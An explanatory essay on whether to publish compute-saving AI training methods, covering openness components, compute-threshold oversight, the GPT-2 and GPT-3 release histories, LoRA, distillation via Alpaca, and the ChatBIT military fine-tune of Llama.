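# The risks of openly publishing efficient AI training methods

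## Training methods, model weights, and the argument over publishing them

A training method is a procedure for producing an AI model. It may be a rule for adjusting the model's internal numbers after each batch of examples (an optimiser), a scheme for rewarding good answers, or a way of splitting the work among many computers. For most of the field's history, researchers routinely published such methods. *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) described a community that had protested against a closed-access journal and whose top conferences pushed for the release of code and data. It also noted that growing worry about misuse had led some people to ask whether those habits should change.

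The concern is greatest for methods that save compute, the computation spent on training or running a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The most capable models need specialised chips that few organisations can afford. Publishing a method that lowers this cost lowers it for everyone who can read the paper and use it, including people the inventors would never have chosen to help. Whether the inventors should still publish depends partly on exactly what they would release.

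### What a laboratory can release

In *Untangling AI Openness*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma object to calling AI systems simply "open" or "closed". They break a system into eight components, from chips and data to the people who do the work, each of which can be more or less open than the rest. A laboratory with a new training method has to choose which of four items to publish: a description of the method, the code, the data and the weights.

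A description of a training method is a paper or technical report that explains what the method does, usually with equations. A reader who can program can implement the method and apply it to their own model and data. The description doesn't include a working model, and it may leave out details needed to make the method work. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, defines "algorithmic insights" as the techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Papers tend to leave out the know-how, such as which settings failed or what broke when the training run got large.

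Code fills some of that gap. Nobel and colleagues distinguish inference code, which defines the model's structure and runs the finished model, from training code, which specifies how the model learns. Someone with the training code can repeat the original experiment, check the result and try to improve on it, without guessing at details the paper left unclear.

An outsider who has the training data can see what the model could have learned and, with the code and enough compute, can retrain it from scratch. Developers guard this data closely. Even Mistral, a company known for openness, declined to describe the training data for its Mistral 7B model, citing competition.

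Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a large language model has billions of them. Whoever holds them can run the model, train it further and remove its safeguards without paying for the original training run or knowing how it was done. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, acknowledge that weights alone do not allow outsiders to reproduce the training, and note that serving and modifying the largest open-weight models still takes substantial compute and expertise.

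Publishing a model's weights gives others one finished capability, which is most useful to people who could never have afforded to train the model. A training method contains no capability itself, but it can be used on future models too, and it is most useful to people who already have chips. Much of the policy debate is about weights, and arguments about weights do not always apply to methods.

### The argument against publishing

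According to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), once critical algorithmic insights reach malicious actors or the public, preventing their use becomes very difficult. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) contains the policy conclusion: governments and developers may need to restrict what researchers can publish, above all where an insight carries high risk. Spelled out, the argument runs roughly like this:

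1. Anyone can copy a published method without limit, and nobody can recall it.
2. The method works whatever its user's purpose.
3. It lowers the compute needed to reach a given capability.
4. More actors can therefore reach that capability.
5. Some of those actors are hostile or careless, and will do harm that they could not have done otherwise.
6. Keeping the method unpublished would prevent that harm, or delay it long enough to matter.

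The claims about copying and purpose are true. Tse and colleagues call the release of weights one-directional because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. The same is true of publishing a method. An optimiser adjusts numbers to reduce a measure of error, and it works the same way on medical notes as on malicious software. A developer can train a finished model to refuse some requests but cannot build refusals into an optimiser.

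Testing a training method can show that it saves compute, but only at the scale tested. Whether the saving would hold in a run a thousand times larger is conjecture until someone does that run. *The Closing Window* (2026) collects estimates of how quickly the compute needed for a given capability is falling across the field, and they range from threefold to sixtyfold per year. That range is wide enough to warrant caution, and the estimates measure the combined effect of many improvements, so any single paper accounts for only part of the fall.

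More efficient training lets more actors build capable models only where compute was the obstacle. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) warn that large training runs are a hard engineering problem and that chips without talented researchers do not guarantee a powerful model. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes progress at the frontier mainly to larger amounts of compute. On this account, efficiency gains lower costs for malicious actors, but not necessarily the cost of the most advanced systems.

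The claim about new harm is a conjecture, and for now it applies only to someone who wants to train a model and could not get what they want by downloading one. Nobel and colleagues cite an estimate that open models often trail closed ones by only about three months. With a gap that small, a criminal group with little money has little reason to train anything from scratch. A training method could more plausibly lead to harm indirectly, if its lower cost lets a company train a strong model, the company releases the weights, and the criminal group downloads them.

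A second version of the argument, which does not depend on criminal misuse, concerns oversight. Several proposals for governing AI rely on a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or limit applies. *The Closing Window* describes two ways in which efficiency undermines such thresholds. If a dangerous model needs less compute than the threshold, authorities must lower the threshold. And as the requirement keeps falling, developers can train such models on small clusters that nobody monitors. In the extreme case, where a single consumer graphics chip is enough, oversight through compute would probably become infeasible. Greater efficiency almost certainly weakens this oversight, but how far it will do so is speculation. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out that researchers need compute to run the experiments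 through which they find better methods, which slows the effect somewhat.

The claim that secrecy would help is the least settled. Whittlestone and Ovadya trace the disagreement to differing beliefs about how large the harms of misuse and of reduced openness are, how well withholding works in practice, and whether much more dangerous systems are coming soon enough to justify new habits now. Two people can therefore accept every fact above and still disagree about publication. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out ways to secure algorithmic insights, but leave each organisation to weigh an insight's value and potential for misuse against the cost of protecting it.

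### The case for open science

If a laboratory claims to have halved the cost of training a model, outsiders cannot check the claim without the method, and preferably the code. Others waste money on the method if the claim is wrong, and they need replication to find out whether it holds only under special conditions. Publication also lets researchers build on each other's work. Whittlestone and Ovadya give this as one of the main reasons for valuing openness, along with a wider spread of the benefits.

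Outside scrutiny covers how developers used a method as well as the method itself. Nobel and colleagues imagine a driverless car that hits a Black woman in a wheelchair at night. Investigators would want the training data to check whether it included enough night scenes and enough people like her. They would also want to know whether the fault lay in the decision logic or the hardware instead. Nobel and colleagues also cite a real case in which researchers found child sexual abuse material in image datasets, a discovery that depended on access to the data.

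Safety research also relies on openness. Some research on the internal workings of models requires direct access to the weights, as Tse and colleagues note, because a paid interface shows only inputs and outputs. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, presents open models and open tools as contributions to safety and compares them to dual-use security software. Cheap training methods help too, because an academic group that wants to study how an unwanted behavior arises during training has to train models, usually many of them, on a university budget.

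A rule against publishing training methods would also affect competition. In the extended version of their paper, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) observe that OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of its language model GPT-2 in 2019 but almost no such information about GPT-4 in 2023. Methods now accumulate inside a few leading companies and spread through leaks, independent discovery and employees who change jobs. These companies already withhold their methods, largely for commercial reasons, so the rule would change little for them. It would do much more harm to universities, small firms and institutions in poorer countries, which have the least compute to spare and are least able to hire people who leave the leading companies.

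Openness does not always favour smaller organisations. A freely published training method is of limited use to a laboratory that cannot get chips. Nobel and colleagues treat openness as an instrumental good, useful or harmful depending on which component is opened and for what purpose, and they warn that technology giants can use it to entrench their position.

The remaining argument is that someone else would soon find the method anyway. If a rival is six months behind, withholding the method delays them by six months. Commey (2026) works this out for the release of models in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*. Suppose that a group without access obtains an adequate substitute at a random time, at a constant rate λ per year. The chance that it still has nothing after t years is e^(−λt). If access would give it a capability gain q, then immediate release adds q·e^(−λt) to its expected capability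 at that date. Commey's baseline rate is 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries, an average wait of 1.05 years, and 0.70 for defenders, an average wait of 1.43 years. After one year, release has added about 39 per cent of q for the adversaries and about 50 per cent for the defenders, so withholding holds back the defenders more.

These rates are assumptions, not measurements, and Commey says the result does not show that release is better. Opportunistic attackers lack both the money and the skill to find a substitute, so their rate is near zero and they gain almost all of q from release. This group probably matters less for training methods than for weights, because people without resources can do little with a more efficient method that still costs millions of dollars to use.

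### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less over time, so more actors can afford it. Training a model to sort a standard set of images with 93 per cent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a fixed sum buys better performance over time, for everyone who spends it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures progress in both ways, as the fall in compute needed for a fixed capability and as the rise in capability at a fixed amount of compute.

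An investment of i dollars buys a compute budget b = f_h(i), where f_h represents the price performance of hardware. That budget yields a performance p = f_a(b), where f_a represents algorithmic efficiency, so p = f_a(f_h(i)). Chip makers improve f_h. A decision about publishing new training methods directly affects only f_a, which those methods improve.

The table assumes a training run that costs $100 million today, algorithmic efficiency that triples every year, and constant chip prices. Tripling is roughly the rate that *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* takes from earlier work. The last two columns give effective compute, which is what the same result would have cost with today's methods.

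| Years from now | Cost of repeating the original run | What $5 million buys | What $100 million buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $5 million | $100 million |
| 1 | $33.3 million | $15 million | $300 million |
| 2 | $11.1 million | $45 million | $900 million |
| 3 | $3.7 million | $135 million | $2.7 billion |
| 4 | $1.2 million | $405 million | $8.1 billion |

After four years, the original run costs about $1.2 million, and $100 million buys 81 times the effective compute, though not a model that is 81 times better, because returns to compute diminish. If chips also double in price performance every two years, as Pilz and colleagues report they have, the cost of the original run falls to about $310,000.

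The group with $5 million can match the original run after about 2.7 years. By then the group with $100 million has also advanced, and it still has twenty times as much effective compute. This is why Pilz and colleagues conclude that large investors reach new capabilities first. If a capability appears once performance passes some level, each efficiency improvement brings every actor closer to that level, and the actor with the largest budget reaches it first because its performance was already the highest.

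The conclusion assumes that spending stays constant, that everyone has equal access to efficiency gains, and that actors can use only models they have trained. None of these simplifying assumptions holds exactly. Large companies have raised their spending much faster than others, which widens their lead. The last assumption fails completely when weights are open, because a small actor can then use a model without paying to train it.

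Publishing a training method gives all developers equal access to its efficiency gains. While the method stays secret, only its owner benefits from the performance effect, and the access effect comes only after a leak or an independent discovery. Publishing therefore gives up the extra lead that secrecy would have brought, but leaves the advantage of a larger budget intact. This is somewhat reassuring for a company worried about competitors, but less reassuring about misuse, since a group that can train a dangerous model can misuse it however far ahead the leader is.

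The leaders' advantage can also run out. As performance nears its ceiling, more compute adds little, so smaller actors catch up. Programs for reading handwritten digits, for example, passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s. Some dangerous capabilities may never have needed much compute. Pilz and colleagues mention AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins and took about a thousandth of the compute of the language model GPT-3. Similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon.

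In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz base their advice to governments on what they call the critical period, the time between a leading developer's discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious or irresponsible actors. In the example above, it lasts 2.7 years if such an actor has $5 million. They stress that capabilities spread even when leading developers share nothing, so the period always ends. They advise governments to first learn what is coming by monitoring the largest computing clusters and requiring the companies that use them to test their models for dangerous capabilities and report the results. Governments should then use the time to prepare, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA or contracting with leading developers for defensive tools. Defence will not always work. For example,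 a very capable protein model may fail to find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one.

Pilz and colleagues want governments to prepare ways of restricting development, including moratoria on specific areas of research, in case capabilities emerge that nobody can defend against. That is the closest they come to advising against publishing methods. Their explicit warning is about releasing the weights of advanced models, which immediately ends the critical period. In *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, Sytsma (2026) also sees limits to restriction. He argues that export controls and similar tools can buy time but may not contain the technology for good, and that controlling whatever turns a model into a harm matters more in the long run.

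## GPT-2 and GPT-3: what withholding achieved

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (individual weights), and declined to release it. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explains that the model learned by predicting the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages, which OpenAI had found by following links that Reddit users rated well. OpenAI had little new method to hide, because GPT-2 was a direct scale-up of an earlier model, GPT, with more than ten times the parameters and the data.

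OpenAI withheld the weights of the full GPT-2 model, the dataset and the training code because it feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate abuse, spam and phishing. It published a technical paper, code for generating text and a much smaller version of the model. The company wrote that controlling research into the underlying techniques would be impossible without slowing AI as a whole. It acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the results, but hoped to limit who did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the implications.

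### Staged release

At first OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. According to MIT Technology Review, it revised its stance in May and adopted what it called a staged release, in which it would release increasingly large versions of the model, ending with the full one. OpenAI wrote in its report on the experiment, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), that the purpose was to allow time between releases to study risks and benefits.

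| 2019 | Largest public version | What came with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | The technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes; private access to the larger versions for selected partners |
| August | 774 million | A model legal agreement for sharing unreleased models |
| November | 1.5 billion | The code, the weights and a program for detecting GPT-2's output |

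OpenAI's early posts give slightly lower parameter counts for the three smaller versions of GPT-2. Synced (2019) reported the final release on 5 November, almost nine months after the announcement.

By then others had already published a full-size copy of GPT-2. In August OpenAI said it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model, and noted that the chip maker NVIDIA had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. None of these groups had made a full-size copy public, but two master's students at Brown University soon did. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues report in *OpenGPT-2* that the students had no experience of language modelling. They took the code of Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington, changed its training objective to match GPT-2's, and kept most of the other settings. They rebuilt the dataset from Reddit links without knowing whether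 their filters matched OpenAI's, and tried unsuccessfully to ask OpenAI about such details. Their model still predicted text about as well as GPT-2 on most of the standard test sets.

The training run used about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google supplied through a research programme. The missing code and data made the work harder but did not prevent it, because OpenAI's paper described the method and another group had published usable code. Withholding the weights therefore delayed public access to a model of this size by a little over six months.

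Other groups had cooperated. Hugging Face, a company that hosts and distributes models, decided not to release a large GPT-2 model of its own, and the start-up AI21 Labs released only a small version of its text generator. But such a delay lasts only if everyone who could end it agrees, and the Brown students thought it was pointless. They reasoned that if two beginners could copy GPT-2, a malicious group could too, and that defenders needed large language models to detect generated text.

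In its November post, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no code, instructions or actual cases. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that misuse was possible by fine-tuning GPT-2 (training it further on a small, chosen set of texts) to produce propaganda for white supremacists, jihadists, Marxists and anarchists.

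This absence of evidence could mean that the delay worked, or that GPT-2 was too erratic to be worth misusing. OpenAI thought misuse would become more likely once such models were more reliable, and admitted that it could not know of every threat. The partners' tests give some evidence about the last stage. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to score the credibility of GPT-2's text out of ten. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million-parameter version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. By this measure, withholding the full model after August did almost nothing to protect readers.

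Most academic language researchers had doubted the danger from the start. The day after the announcement, Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, summarised their complaints that GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it for publicity. Jack Clark, a co-author of OpenAI's announcement, later became more cautious about using imagined future risks to justify present policy (quoted in Willison, 2024), though he still wanted governments to monitor AI's spread and effects.

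Training the model once required $50,000 or a sponsor, but the price has since fallen sharply. Willison (2026) reproduces figures from the researcher Andrej Karpathy, who puts the original training cost at about $43,000 and can now train a slightly better model for about $73, in three hours on one machine with eight chips. The cost has fallen by a factor of about 2.5 per year. Better chips account for some of the decline, and many of the recent savings came from a public code repository.

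### Does publication help attackers or defenders?

Both sides in the GPT-2 dispute borrowed arguments from computer security. OpenAI called its delay "responsible disclosure", the term for warning a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. Its critics replied that secrecy is a poor defence and that defenders need to study the attack. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) ask whether these arguments carry over to AI. Their framework compares how much publishing a result helps people who would misuse it with how much it helps people who would protect against that misuse.

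A publication doesn't help attackers who would have had the knowledge anyway or who cannot use it. It most helps people who can apply a result but could not discover it, who are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the Goldilocks zone. Who falls in this zone depends on what is published. A new idea matters most to skilled groups that nearly found it themselves. Code helps less skilled groups, because skilled ones can write their own from the paper. Weights help those who cannot pay for training.

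Defenders must also be able to obtain the knowledge and use it. Beyond that, a fix must be possible, someone must work on it, and it must reach the people at risk without too much expense or disruption. Software does well on all of these conditions. Programmers can often repair a flaw within weeks, usually completely, and automatic updates carry the repair to millions of machines. Attackers would probably have found the flaw themselves, so they learn less from disclosure than it might seem.

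Flaws in locks are much harder to fix than flaws in software. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks, building by building, and locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility. Shevlane and Dafoe think that AI often resembles locks more than software, because AI systems can take the place of people in social life. They cite criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone. The criminals exploited the habit of recognising people by their voices, which is too useful to give up and can't be fixed with an update.

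Defenders can use AI to detect AI-generated content, but Shevlane and Dafoe argue that attackers can test their output against a detector and keep whatever passes. Grover's developers found that the articles left after a detector had filtered its output were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of them. Even a good detector may be impractical. Detecting cloned voices, for example, might require monitoring ordinary telephone calls.

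OpenAI's detector caught about 95 per cent of the full GPT-2 model's output, but OpenAI had said in August that a working system would probably need 99.9 per cent accuracy or better. If a website received a million posts, 10,000 of them machine-written, a detector that classified 95 per cent of each kind correctly would catch 9,500 machine-written posts and wrongly flag 49,500 human ones. About five in six of the posts it flagged would therefore be human. At 99.9 per cent accuracy, it would wrongly flag 990 human posts.

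Releasing models helped with detection, because detectors trained on the output of larger models were more accurate. But much of that benefit did not require releasing the weights publicly. In May, OpenAI had already published about 250,000 samples for each model and sampling setting, and it had given researchers at the University of Texas private access so they could study how fine-tuning affects detection.

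The evidence on independent discovery is more mixed. Shevlane and Dafoe distinguish between rebuilding a model from a paper and coming up with the idea, which far fewer people can do. The Brown students had read OpenAI's paper, so their success shows that withholding weights is a weak barrier once the method is public, but not how long GPT-2 would have taken to reappear without the paper. It probably wouldn't have taken very long, since GPT-2 was a larger version of GPT.

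Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security more than it helps in "a significant fraction of cases". GPT-2 supports their point about weak defences but not their point about harm, because OpenAI found none. They also leave out the ordinary benefits of science, which could justify publishing a result even when it helps attackers more than defenders.

Their most disputable recommendation is that researchers should disregard the argument that someone else will soon publish the result anyway, and instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This stops researchers from using each other as an excuse to publish. But a laboratory that cannot control what others publish still has to decide what withholding its own work would achieve, and in 2019 two students were able to undo the withholding of GPT-2.

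### The Partnership on AI's recommendations

If withholding works only when others join in, the field needs shared rules. OpenAI took this problem to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, universities and civil-society groups. The two organizations held a dinner on publication norms soon after the GPT-2 announcement and began a joint research project a few months later. The project was to draw up questions for scientists to ask before publishing, and possible procedures for making publication decisions.

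In 2021 the Partnership made six recommendations in a white paper, *Managing the Risks of AI Research*. It asked researchers to disclose more in their papers about the possible consequences of their work, and to make it normal to discuss them. It said heads of research should review the consequences earlier in a project and praise staff who identify harmful ones. It also said conferences and journals should consider consequences in peer review and set up a separate process for risky papers.

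None of this establishes which training methods a laboratory should keep secret, or for how long. The recommendations are voluntary, concern procedure, and conflict with the field's system of rewards. Shevlane's doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, draws on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community. It describes how conference papers bring researchers status and jobs. Researchers who publish a method can demand a citation but have no say in how others use the method. Shevlane concludes that a field organised this way is an insecure base for new controls.

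### GPT-3 and the models that followed

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020, publishing a paper on the method but withholding the weights, much as it had at first with GPT-2. This time it offered paid access to the model through an API rather than releasing the weights in stages. Two students had copied GPT-2, but GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, and copying it was far beyond their means.

*Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier's 2022 study for Rethink Priorities, follows what happened next. Cottier examined GPT-3 and eight similar models. Seven of the nine met his definition of "GPT-3-like", which was a dense network (one that uses all of its parameters on every word) trained with at least 10²³ FLOP to predict text. The other two were weaker but interesting for other reasons. The sample covers only publicly known models of one kind, and many of the figures are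 best guesses. Cottier warned that most of the cells in his database would stay empty.

Other leading laboratories caught up quickly. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, after seven months, but announced it much later. Outsiders waited about two years. In May 2022 Meta published OPT-175B, an explicit attempt to replicate GPT-3, and gave the weights to researchers whose applications it approved. BLOOM, a similar model that anyone could download, followed that summer. In November 2022 Cottier was still 90 per cent confident that nobody could freely download a model clearly better than GPT-3. The true delay may be longer than his headline figure of 23 months, because he later said he would probably no longer count OPT-175B as a successful replication.

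The main obstacle to reproducing GPT-3 was compute. Cottier estimates that the final training run cost $12 million, and that all the computing for the project, including experiments and failures, cost $49 million. The second obstacle was staff, because he thinks a team needed at least two years of combined experience with models of a billion parameters or more. Money could make up for some lack of skill. With about $2 million for compute, only the best three to seven laboratories could have reproduced GPT-3, but with $10 million, four experienced people might have managed it. Data was comparatively cheap, and knowledge of the method was hardly an obstacle because most of it was public.

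In the cases Cottier studied, developers almost always published the details of their algorithms and training settings, but they shared code, datasets and model weights much less often. Five of the nine models came without training code, and only one came with its complete dataset. Cottier knew of no GPT-3-like model before OPT-175B whose weights had left the organisation that made it. He thinks developers described their methods mainly because other researchers expected it and because credible, checkable results attract talented staff.

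He also estimated how much each decision helped those who followed, including EleutherAI, a volunteer collective that set out to copy GPT-3 and ended up with a 20-billion-parameter model. The ranges in brackets are his 90 per cent intervals.

| Item | Public? | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| The research findings | Yes | Without the papers, 6 months (1–18) before another group made the same discovery |
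| GPT-3's training settings | Yes | Saved a replicator 8 per cent (1–20) of the compute cost |
| GPT-3's training code | No | Release would have saved EleutherAI 2 months (1–6) and Meta 2 weeks (1–6) |
| Large, ready-made datasets | Mostly no | Their absence cost EleutherAI 4 weeks (1–10) |

Keeping GPT-3's weights private worked for about two years because few groups could afford to train their own version. OpenAI had also described GPT-2's method while withholding its weights, but that lasted only about six months, when training a copy cost $50,000. These are only two cases, and a group must also want a copy before it will pay for one. Still, they suggest that the protection from withholding weights depends heavily on the price of training. Anything that lowers that price weakens the protection, including an efficient method published by someone else.

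One such method appeared in March 2022, when DeepMind published new scaling laws, formulas for how a model's performance depends on its size and training data. The compute for a training run is roughly C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. According to DeepMind's formula, a model with 15 billion parameters would perform equally well if trained on 1.17 trillion tokens, which would take about 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP. The finding thus cut the compute needed to match GPT-3 by about two-thirds without any new chips, and the smaller model would also take less compute to run. It came too late to help Meta with OPT-175B, whose final training run cost only $1.7 million mainly because of better hardware.

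The weights mattered because using a model is much cheaper than developing one. Cottier estimates that someone with a model like BLOOM could produce text equal to 1 per cent of all tweets for a year with about $160,000 of computing and $250,000 of labour. That would be a large disinformation campaign at a small fraction of GPT-3's cost. He concludes that people who want to limit such uses should focus on model development, which is expensive and done by few developers.

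Cottier ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities first among the things that sped up the copying, ahead of sponsored compute and open-source training tools. Other top laboratories already had the staff and chips but did not appreciate how useful such a model would be. This complicates any policy of withholding, because a developer that announces its model is too dangerous to release shows them how useful it is. The developer can avoid this for a while by delaying the paper as well. He thinks OpenAI could have published the GPT-3 paper four months earlier than it did and DeepMind the Gopher paper nine months earlier, and that both held back partly to delay wider access to a powerful model.

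### Did publication dry up?

Cottier was 70 per cent confident that Google, DeepMind and OpenAI would publish less than they had in the previous three years. He expected commercial secrecy, the wish to keep a lead and fear of misuse to outweigh the rewards of openness, and he thought publishing less would be beneficial overall. The forecast proved right for OpenAI within months, when the company kept details of GPT-4 secret.

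Cottier expected smaller groups to resent their lack of access. He was 70 per cent confident that, over the five years to late 2027, at least one developer would stay within a year of the best models and deliberately share its own. His example was Meta, but the Chinese company DeepSeek has since fitted the description better, publishing its R1 model in 2025 with both the weights and an account of the training method. Cottier thought such sharing would more likely than not shrink substantially after the five years, either because the leaders would be out of reach or because even the sharers would find it too risky.

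## Fine-tuning and distillation: building on another developer's model

The groups that copied GPT-2 and GPT-3 trained their copies from scratch. Starting from another developer's finished model avoids most of the cost of that training. Fine-tuning, or further training on a small dataset, requires the model's weights. Distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another, requires only those outputs, so it also works when the other model's weights are secret.

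### Low-rank adaptation

Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every weight in a model. It takes far less computing than the original training run because the new dataset is small, but it needs a lot of memory. Adam, the most common optimiser, keeps two running averages for each weight it trains, and the machine must also store the weight itself and its latest correction. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) puts the total for GPT-3 at 1.2 terabytes. Each fine-tuned version was another file of 350 gigabytes.

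Hu and colleagues, who worked at Microsoft, proposed a cheaper procedure and named it low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Most of the weights in a language model sit in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. A layer of the model takes a list of numbers x and multiplies it by a matrix W. Ordinary fine-tuning replaces W with W + ΔW, where ΔW is the accumulated change. LoRA leaves W fixed and builds the change from two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer computes

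h = Wx + BAx

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The user chooses a rank r far smaller than d and k. Training adjusts only B and A.

Suppose W is 4,096 by 4,096, a common size in models with about 7 billion parameters. It holds about 16.8 million weights. At rank 8, B (4,096 by 8) and A (8 by 4,096) each hold 32,768 values, so LoRA trains 65,536 values, one for every 256 weights in W. The product BA is also 4,096 by 4,096, so LoRA can change every weight in W. But it can't change them all independently, because each row of BA is a weighted sum of the eight rows of A.

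Hu and colleagues guessed that this restriction would do little harm to performance, since adapting a model to a new task might need changes in only a few directions. Their experiments supported this. On GPT-3, a rank of one or two was enough, although the full rank was 12,288. On GLUE, a standard set of language tests, a RoBERTa model with 355 million parameters averaged 89.0 with LoRA, which trained 0.8 million values, and 88.9 with ordinary fine-tuning. But GLUE mostly tests sentence classification, and Hu and colleagues expected harder tasks to need more trained values.

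B starts as all zeros, so BA is zero and the model at first behaves exactly as it did before. After training, the user can add BA to W, and the adapted model then runs as fast as the original. Older methods lacked this advantage. One inserted small extra layers, called adapters, which slowed a mid-sized GPT-2 by 20 to 30 per cent when it handled one request at a time.

The user can also store B and A separately. In one GPT-3 setup they took up 35 megabytes, so a hundred adapted versions needed about 354 gigabytes instead of 35 terabytes. LoRA trained 10,000 times fewer values, but it cut the memory needed for training only about threefold, from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, because the whole model must still fit in memory. It also let each chip process about a third more text per second during training.

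Microsoft released the code with the paper, and other researchers have built on it since. *BaLoRA* (2026) proposes a variant for large models that starts from the same formula. *Towards Adapting Open-Source Large Language Models for Expert-Level Clinical Note Generation* (2024) describes a typical benign use. The researchers adapted Meta's open-weight, 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to write clinical notes, using LoRA at rank 8 and training less than 1 per cent of the weights.

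### Distillation and Alpaca

Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, traces distillation to a 2015 paper by Google researchers (Toner, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). The researchers wanted to compress large models for recognising images and speech, so they trained a small "student" model to imitate a large "teacher".

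The student learns from the teacher's probabilities. Imagine that a teacher looks at a photograph of a wolf and assigns 90 per cent to "wolf", 9 per cent to "dog" and 1 per cent to "cat". A human label for the same photograph would contain only the word "wolf". The teacher's numbers also show that wolves look more like dogs than like cats, and this helps the student learn from fewer examples. To bring out the smaller probabilities, the Google researchers divided the teacher's raw scores z by a number T, the temperature, before converting them:

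p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

At T = 1 the probabilities in the example are unchanged, and at T = 2 they become about 70, 22 and 7 per cent. The student trains to match the T = 2 figures.

Companies that sell access to language models usually return text without the full list of probabilities for each word, so distilling these models is cruder. A developer sends the teacher many prompts, saves the answers and fine-tunes the student on them. Toner describes this as a common way to produce training data. Google distils its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models from its larger ones. Academics distil commercial models for research, which the companies mostly accept as long as nobody builds a competing product.

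In March 2023, a group at Stanford University showed how cheaply distillation and fine-tuning can be combined. *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) used Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA as the student and text-davinci-003, a descendant of GPT-3 that OpenAI sold through its API, as the teacher. Starting from 175 examples written by people, the teacher generated 52,000 instructions with answers for less than $500. Fine-tuning LLaMA on them took three hours on eight data-centre chips and cost less than $100. The Stanford group adjusted all the weights, but a programmer soon repeated the work with LoRA on a single consumer graphics card.

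The five student authors then compared answers without knowing which model had produced them. They preferred Alpaca's answer 90 times and the teacher's 89 times. The test was small, the judges had a stake in the result, and the prompts were mostly short everyday requests, on which a weaker model can look as good as a strong one. The $600 price is also a little misleading, because it covered only the last step of a process whose expensive part Meta and OpenAI had already paid for. Meta reported that training the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA took about 82,000 chip-hours, while Alpaca's fine-tuning took 24.

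Stanford published the data and code but held back Alpaca's weights, and it soon took down the public demonstration because of hosting costs and the model's false statements. It also forbade commercial use, as Meta's licence for LLaMA required. OpenAI's terms barred customers from using its outputs to develop competing models. But anyone willing to ignore these terms could follow the published recipe with LLaMA's weights, an OpenAI account and $600.

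### Two unintended uses of open weights

In *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use on back of Meta's Llama* (Reuters, November 2024), Pomfret and Pang reported on a Chinese paper about a system named ChatBIT. The paper's six authors came from three institutions, two of them under the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of the People's Liberation Army. They fine-tuned an early Llama model with 13 billion parameters for military dialogue and question answering, and presented the result as a tool for gathering and processing intelligence and supporting operational decisions.

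According to the paper, ChatBIT outperformed some other models that were roughly 90 per cent as capable as GPT-4. The paper does not explain how this was measured, or whether ChatBIT had been put into service. Meta replied that its acceptable use policy forbade any use by the Chinese military, and that one outdated American model was irrelevant compared with China's own spending on AI. Joelle Pineau, then Meta's head of AI research, doubted that the training set had added much capability, because it contained only about 100,000 military dialogue records, a tiny amount compared with the trillions of tokens in an ordinary training run.

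Pineau was defending her employer's policy, but her technical point is sound. Training on a hundred thousand dialogues can teach a model military vocabulary and the form of a good answer, but it can't make a weak 13-billion-parameter model strong. A military-linked institution did use open weights to build ChatBIT against the wishes of their developer, who could only object. But this doesn't show that the Chinese military gained an ability it would otherwise have lacked, and by 2024 Chinese companies were publishing capable open-weight models of their own.

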